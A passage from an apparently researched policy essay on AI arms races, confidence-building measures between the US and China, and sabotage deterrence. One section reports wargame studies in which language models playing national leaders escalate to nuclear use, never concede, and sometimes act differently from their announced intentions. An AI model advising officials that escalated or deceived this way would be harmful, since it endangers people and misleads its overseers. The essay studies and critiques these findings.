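AI Frontiers argues that an AI arms race is already under way and may be more intense than earlier ones, because leaders believe the loser will get nothing. Germany's fleet remained a serious threat to Britain even though Germany launched only 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to the American 3,700. Leaders may think they couldn't tolerate a similar gap in AI, especially if they fear a rival's lead would become permanent. Rendall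 and colleagues agree that many Americans now believe there is a race, but they don't think China yet appears determined to be first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Scharre's view was less reassuring than his title suggests. He thought that states were caught in a security dilemma over AI, and that each might automate more of its forces for fear that the other would react faster. Believing that there is a race, rightly or wrongly, could also lead militaries to cut corners on testing. Hegseth's memo seems to support this, since it referred to an "AI arms race" and told officials to remove obstacles to fielding.

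Huntington's definition of an arms race, which has no spending threshold, fits the present competition better than Wallace's. But it excludes buildups that are not responses to another state, which may include much of the recent American programme. The evidence probably best fits two parallel modernisations, in which each government uses the other to justify spending but seldom waits to see what the other has done. Better information about the rival would slow such programmes only if the governments were willing to act on it.

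### Language models as national leaders

Because there are few clear replies between governments to study, some researchers have had language models play the governments instead. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight imaginary nations and had a single model run all of them in each simulation. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times.

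Each simulation lasted 14 turns of one day each. A nation could choose up to three of 27 actions a turn, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and could also send messages. Building up its forces raised a nation's military capacity by one point, and disarming lowered it by one. Average military capacity rose for every model in every scenario, although disarming brought benefits such as greater political stability. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks.

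Rivera and colleagues read the rising capacity as a sign of an arms race. But each model might have added forces whatever its rivals did, especially since the instructions gave some nations conflicting goals. The simulation also left out almost everything that determines a reaction time. The detection lag was a day at most, because nations learned at the end of each day what the others had done, and the fielding time was zero, because new forces appeared at once. The researchers list the lack of delay among the study's limitations.

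*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and a different kind of problem. In each game, two players led opposing nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one.

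At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of all-out nuclear attack. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

The finding most relevant to reaction times is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models, but with one it won six of eight. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 meant tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant all-out war. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) calls this "the deadline effect". Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain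 the whole change.

The game also included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. In *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic on an online forum counted 46 accidents and objected that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. Accidents did cause two of the three all-out wars, but the objection matters less for the finding about deadlines, because GPT-5.2 had already chosen moves of 725 and 950 in those two games, well above the level of tactical nuclear use.

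A more basic criticism is that such games provide evidence about language models, not about the people who run governments. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that wargames are meant to study human judgement under pressure. They also find the models' aggression unsurprising. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on those texts would learn both the emphasis on threats and the exaggeration.

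The criticism is persuasive for arms races, because Payne's leaders started with arsenals they could not enlarge, and neither study included a legislature, a budget or a factory, which account for much of the delay in real buildups. The studies are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials with too much information to absorb might come to approve a model's proposals with little thought. Agent Network, which is meant to support decisions throughout a campaign, could test this well below the nuclear level.

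Researchers may also struggle to test models before militaries use them. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Payne published his results about two months later. A military that met the 30-day target would have been using the model for more than a month by then.

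## Which measures could slow replies to military AI, and who could run them?

Outsiders could give governments more time to respond to a buildup of drones or data centres, because both take months or years to build and are hard to hide. Outsiders could do much less about software. Governments have so far agreed on little more than talks. In November 2024 the United States and China said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Inspections of military AI and notice periods for fielding it are still only proposals.

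The table lists six measures by the part of the timing they would change, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What changes | What an outsider could check | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of deployments and exercises | Detection lag is shorter | Number, type and visible behaviour of the machines | Suggestion for AI, though European rules cover troops and heavy weapons |
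| Incident hotline | A government can use its decision lag better | Whether anyone answers | US–Chinese agreement in principle |
| Shared testing standards | Fielding time is longer on both sides | Published procedures, but not the tests themselves | US–Chinese plan to exchange practices |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous systems | Fewer accidents prompt a reply | How the machines behave | Suggestion, with naval precedents |
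| Declared and inspected computing facilities | Detection lag is shorter | Buildings, chips and electricity use | Suggestion |
| Notice period for fielding | Warning time is longer | New fleets, but rarely software updates | Suggestion |

Most measures that could slow replies to military AI are confidence-building measures. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) distinguishes measures that deal with capabilities, such as data exchanges and verification, from those that deal with behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks. The United States and China have made progress mainly on behavioural measures. As of 2024, governments had still held no advanced multilateral talks on what confidence-building measures for AI would look like, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2024).

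### Notice of deployments and exercises

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing in 2021 for CNAS, a Washington research institute, suggest that two militaries operating near each other in disputed areas could announce when and where they will send autonomous machines. They also suggest direct talks, in which one side could ask how a machine is likely to behave before meeting it at sea.

The Vienna Document requires 42 days' notice of large exercises in Europe. Its thresholds are based on numbers of troops and heavy weapons such as tanks, so an exercise with thousands of drones and few soldiers might fall below them. Governments could add a threshold for uncrewed vehicles and invite observers to count the machines and watch what they do. But observers could not easily tell whether a person was controlling each drone remotely, and a military could hide its best software by running a simpler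 version during the exercise.

Exercises usually come late in a programme, when the machines already exist, so giving notice of them does more to prevent a false alarm about an attack than to give early warning of a buildup. To give early warning, governments would need to announce purchases and new units. An outside body could collect the notices and send them to both sides at the same time, as the American mission in the Sinai did with its reports.

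### Incident hotlines

Washington and Beijing agreed to set up their AI channel at a summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government calling it a channel for "AI incidents" and the White House calling it one for "SI incidents". The White House used "SI" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

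Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each country should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. An accident with a military drone might fit the planned military memorandum better than a channel for failures of commercial models.

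A hotline also needs someone willing to answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before a crisis begins. Frequent calls about minor matters would at least make a refusal unusual.

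Hotlines mostly give governments extra hours in a crisis rather than extra months in a buildup, but they could still prevent some reflexive buildups. If an autonomous vessel fires on a patrol boat, the boat's government needs to know whether anyone ordered the attack. A deliberate attack gives it a reason to arm, but if the software failed, it may only need an apology and a repair. A phone call cannot settle this, since the other side would probably call the attack an accident either way. A neutral laboratory trusted by both governments could examine the vessel's records, if the vessel's owner would hand them over.

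Outsiders could also keep a record of past accidents. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on military AI diplomacy, mentions hopes for a shared database of incidents involving military AI. If governments knew how often such systems malfunction, they could better judge whether the latest incident was a malfunction. The UN's directory of contact points for cyber incidents is a possible model for countries outside the US–Chinese channel. The directory needs improving, though, and NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia called for this in July 2026.

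### Shared testing standards

Militaries could agree on how thoroughly to test an AI system before using it. Horowitz and Scharre think militaries could publish their testing procedures without revealing technical details or test results. Similarly, the United States encourages other countries to carry out legal reviews of new weapons but doesn't share its own.

Testing standards would lengthen fielding times, but they would not give either side more time to decide. Suppose a standard adds three months of tests. If both sides follow it, their time to spare stays the same, as it does under an embargo that delays both equally. If only one side follows it, that side has three months less to spare, so a government that expects its rival to skip the tests is tempted to skip them too.

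The benefit is that both sides field more reliable systems and cause fewer accidents. Horowitz and Scharre point out that this is also the main drawback, because an enemy's weapons would work better. A government has to judge whether a rival's AI is more dangerous when it is reliable or when it is unreliable. Unreliable AI is probably worse in a system that might start a war by mistake, but probably not in one that guides missiles in a war already under way.

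Outsiders could not enforce a testing standard or easily check that a military had followed it. The American and Chinese governments plan to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But Hegseth's orders to field new models within 30 days leave American testers little room to adopt a slower standard.

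### Rules for encounters between autonomous systems

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other and manoeuvring dangerously. Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles. Under one possible rule, both sides would program their machines never to shoot first, though they could return fire.

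Such rules suit AI because other countries can see what a machine does, even though they can't read its code. A monitor with radar and cameras could record encounters in a disputed strait, much as the American posts recorded movements in the Sinai passes. The recordings would show whether the machine's owner was keeping the peacetime rules, but not how the machine would behave in a war.

Two other measures could support the rules. Militaries could mark autonomous machines with lights, paint or a radio signal. But a military might gain by mislabelling a machine, and a signal that the other side trusted but misunderstood could be worse than none. Governments could also keep autonomous machines out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones. But the most dangerous areas are often claimed by two countries, and each may refuse to keep its machines out for fear of weakening its claim.

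Older rules have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet dangerous encounters continued. Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements, but they mostly kept to a rule against using firearms, which probably saved lives. Before the First World War, naval rules required attackers to warn merchant ships. Submarines had to surface and expose themselves to do this, so their commanders eventually stopped obeying. An agreement on autonomous systems is likely to fail in the same way if complying with it makes the systems easy to destroy.

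### Declared and inspected computing facilities

Developers train the most advanced AI models on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Governments could declare every site above an agreed size. Inspectors would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records and check that the power supply matched the declaration. This would shorten the detection lag for a large new AI project, because a rival site would be hard to build without buying recorded chips.

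Counting a country's chips shows how much computing power it has, but not how it uses that power. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a detailed record of the training. Inspectors would rerun parts of it to see whether the recorded steps led to the saved snapshots. A developer that had secretly trained a different model would struggle to produce a matching record.

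This would bring inspectors close to a country's most valuable software, so it faces Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. A meter on the power line, like the sensor at the exit of the Soviet missile factory, would be safer but reveal less. Even the address of a secret data centre would help an enemy attack it.

Inspecting data centres would help most with a pause in developing the most advanced models. Gan's calculations concern such a pause, and in them the response window falls from 12 months to under six within two years. Inspections would help less with ordinary military AI, because software that steers a drone or finds tanks in a photograph takes far less computing to train, and a government could instead adapt an existing commercial model.

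### Notice periods for fielding

A notice period would require a military to announce a new AI weapon some months before using it. The 1902 pact between Argentina and Chile required 18 months' notice, and the 1936 naval treaty required four months. The table applies the idea to the two cases in the previous section, a rival updating its drones' software and a rival building a new fleet.

| Rival's programme | Warning time without notice | Time to reply | Time to spare without notice | Notice given | Time to spare with notice |
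|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | −1 month | 1 month | −2 months | 3 months before use | 2 months |
| New drone fleet | 12 months | 24 months | −12 months | 12 months before the fleet's construction | 12 months |

In theory the rule helps in both cases, but a government could check compliance only for the fleet, because it can see factories, storage sites and new units. If a military installed new software two months early, its rival might never find out. The rival would then be worse off than with no rule, because it waited while the other side did not.

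Under the 1936 treaty, a navy that changed a ship's design had to restart the four-month wait. A military that updates its software every month could never field anything under such a rule. Governments could instead require notice when a machine gains a new ability, such as attacking without a person's approval. That would cover far fewer updates, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as approval.

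States at war would probably refuse any notice period or demand an exemption. Either would leave out Russia and Ukraine, which have been adapting their drones throughout their war. A notice period would therefore suit rivals arming against each other in peacetime, such as the United States and China. No government appears to have offered one for military AI.

### What governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a text from a military AI summit in Seoul, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. China was evidently more willing to make this commitment jointly with the United States than in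 a multilateral document.

Neither side can verify the pledge, but that matters less than it would for a limit on weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had argued three years earlier that states would probably sign such a pledge only if it already matched their plans, so either side would lose little if the other cheated. For the same reason, the pledge probably changed little. It also doesn't limit how quickly either country adds AI to its other forces.

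The Seoul meeting was part of the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) series, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports more than 1,500 registered participants. The summit's non-binding final text contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, robust testing and clear chains of command. It encourages governments to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", so each government can decide what to leave out.

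Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed that day (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not (RBC-Ukraine, *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*, 2026). Three weeks later the number had reached 40, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (Harjani and Liu, 2026) notes that this was the first of the three texts that neither great power endorsed, and that it left out three recommendations from the summits' own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks and a network of experts. The forum and the network would have been the most useful to an outsider trying to slow a buildup.

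Just Security reports that the United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023 and set up working groups to apply it, but this work stopped after the change of administration in 2025. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, warning of "a global governance regime" over the technology. The resolution passed and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that delegates considered information exchanges and a ban on AI in targeting, but Russia strongly opposed anything binding, and the delegates mostly agreed to continue the talks. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, suggests that the talks could grow into a permanent forum.

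Separate UN talks cover autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person intervening. A group of government experts has held these talks since 2017 under a 1981 convention on conventional weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe growing support for banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. The experts disagree on how to define these weapons. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, while most others think that selecting a target already includes identifying it. A notice period would need a similar definition, because governments would have to know which weapons to announce.

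On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

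Supporters could take the issue to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997. Either route would avoid a veto, but the largest military powers would probably not join. Even a treaty they joined might not slow a buildup, because the talks deal mostly with how armed forces may use autonomous weapons. A government could follow every rule and still double its drone fleet in reply to a rival.

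### Who could act as the third party?

An outsider needs access to information about what the rivals are doing, credibility with both, and ideally some leverage over them, but none of the candidates has all three.

| Candidate | Access | Trust from Washington and Beijing | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | Whatever governments report | Higher in Beijing than in Washington | Very little |
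| Middle powers | Mostly through conferences they host | Depends on the country | Little, except where they supply chip technology |
| Neutral technical institutes | By invitation | Depends on their staff and funding | None |
| Chip suppliers | Records of sales | Low in Beijing | High |
| AI companies | Some records of how customers use their models | Low outside their own country | Some, mostly over their own armed forces |

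**UN bodies** can collect notices and host talks. The General Assembly asked UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, to support the June meeting and write a factual summary of it. At the Spanish summit, UNIDIR led discussions on how to put principles into practice (UNIDIR, 2026). Neither body has inspectors like the IAEA's, and the American vote of October 2025 suggests that the United States would oppose creating any.

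**Middle powers** have kept the diplomacy going. The Netherlands and South Korea also have unusual leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. But both countries are American allies, and the Netherlands has used its position mainly to limit sales to China. Beijing may find Brazil easier to accept as a third party. Brazil was one of seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons before the November meeting, and it has exchanged nuclear inspections with Argentina, a former rival, for three decades.

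**Technical institutes** can sometimes work where governments can't. In 1986 a private American group placed seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site while the two governments were still arguing about verification. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly, Mishra and Murphy work, runs a project called CATALINK to build a resilient communications system for crises. An institute could also run an incident database or examine a crashed drone. It would need scientists from both countries and funding from outside their militaries, or one side would dismiss its findings.

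**Chip suppliers** know who has bought large numbers of AI chips and can refuse to sell more. But the most important suppliers must follow American law. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls delay only one rival, which can make the other side's decisions more reflexive.

Suppose both rivals are in the position of the opening section's example, where a new weapon takes 36 months, the other side learns of it at month 12, and a reply takes 18 months. Each has 6 months to spare. If an export control adds 12 months to everything one country builds, its rival's time to spare rises to 18 months. But the restricted country now needs 30 months to reply, so its time to spare falls to minus 6 months. To be ready in time, it would have to commit to a reply 6 months before it learned of the weapon. It also has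 a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the control over time.

A supplier that wanted to slow both sides would have to apply the same rule to both. It could, for example, delay deliveries to any country that refused inspection, but the US government is unlikely to let American companies withhold chips from its own armed forces.

**AI companies** may notice a military buildup before anyone else, since they can see demand for their models rise. But they may not see how customers use a model on a classified network, and a company that publishes its model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, may have no record of its use. A rival would also doubt a report from a company that sells to its enemy. Companies could be more useful by supplying testing methods that both sides adopt.

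Outsiders' contributions have been modest. Governments and UN bodies have hosted meetings, and institutes have studied measures and designed communications systems. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief, calls for joint verification by the United States and China, but no outsider seems to have both governments' permission to inspect anything.

### Does restraint help the less scrupulous side?

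The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the Spanish summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They want responsible limits on military AI but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries do. Horowitz and Scharre raise the related concern that democracies may be more likely to keep agreements, because their bureaucracies check compliance carefully. A democracy that cut its AI programmes because it trusted a rival's promise would be exposed if the rival cheated.

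Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that restraint can serve a country's own interests even when it does not trust its rival. Their model concerns superintelligence and assumes that a country that races runs a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. In a simplified version, a country that was sure to beat its rival would have an 85 per cent chance of a safe win, valued at 1, and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, the expected value of racing is 0.70. If it is ten times as bad, the expected value is minus 0.65, and the country would do better if both sides paused.

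In the model's intermediate cases, both countries may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other to stop. Or the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the country behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake it. This second result is close to what Brekelmans' colleagues fear.

The argument for restraint is also weaker for most military AI. If software that sorts drone video fails, much of the harm falls on the military that uses it, and the failure does not threaten everyone. A failure in AI that can launch nuclear weapons could, which may be why Washington and Beijing were able to agree on human control of nuclear weapons but on little else.

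A better reply to Brekelmans' dilemma is that many of the measures require very little restraint. A hotline doesn't take any drones out of service, and a military that announces an exercise gives up only some secrecy. Notice periods and long tests do give a cheater an advantage. A government can limit this danger by applying them first to things it can watch, such as fleets, and by reserving the right to stop complying if the other side cheats.

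### Does software defeat verification?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with missiles to show why it is harder to verify. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and experts in any country could repeat such a measurement and agree on the result. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers study the internal parts of neural networks to work out what they do, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

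This objection is convincing for software already installed on military machines, but much less so for data centres, factories, drones and trained units, which leave physical traces. It would be very hard to verify a treaty limiting what a drone's software may do, but much easier to verify a limit on the number of drones. Hardware is also the slow part of a buildup, so inspectors could still help with the decisions that are hardest to reverse. A government that fears a rival's secret software update would be safer relying on its own ability to update quickly.

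Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and present confidence-building measures as another tool. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, is more pessimistic about both. Its objection is mainly political, since the American government has said it wants to dominate autonomous weapons, and better sensors would not change that aim.

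### Would the threat of sabotage work better than delay?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to restrain an AI race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then attack its power supply with computer viruses, and finally bomb the data centre. If every state expected this, none would try. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

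Being able to sabotage a rival's project could in principle make a government more patient than if it could only respond with a matching buildup, because a state that has prepared for sabotage can act quickly. Suppose a rival's project will take 12 months and a government learns of it at month 6. If the government needs 9 months to build a competing system, it will finish three months after the rival even if it starts at once. If it can disable the project within two weeks, it has five and a half months to find out what the project is for before it has to act.

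The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name implies. Nuclear retaliation responds to an unmistakable attack, whereas a state that threatens sabotage has to act before the harm occurs, on evidence that a data centre is part of a bid for dominance and not a commercial project. That evidence may be poor. In the earlier example of an inspector who often raises false alarms, a single alarm was right only 44 per cent of the time. Acting on a false alarm is also more dangerous here, because bombing a data centre could start a war, while arming unnecessarily wastes money.

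Attacks can also make it harder to see what a rival is doing. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors lost track of much of its enriched uranium. A state that expected an attack on its data centres would try to bury, hide or spread them out, and would be less willing to declare them to inspectors. Sabotage works best against one large project in one place, and could not easily stop a military from copying a finished model onto thousands of drones.

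Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognised several of these dangers and wanted states to make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres away from cities and accept more transparency about AI projects. Declaring facilities and allowing inspections would also help, because a government that could confirm that a new data centre was harmless would have no reason to attack it.
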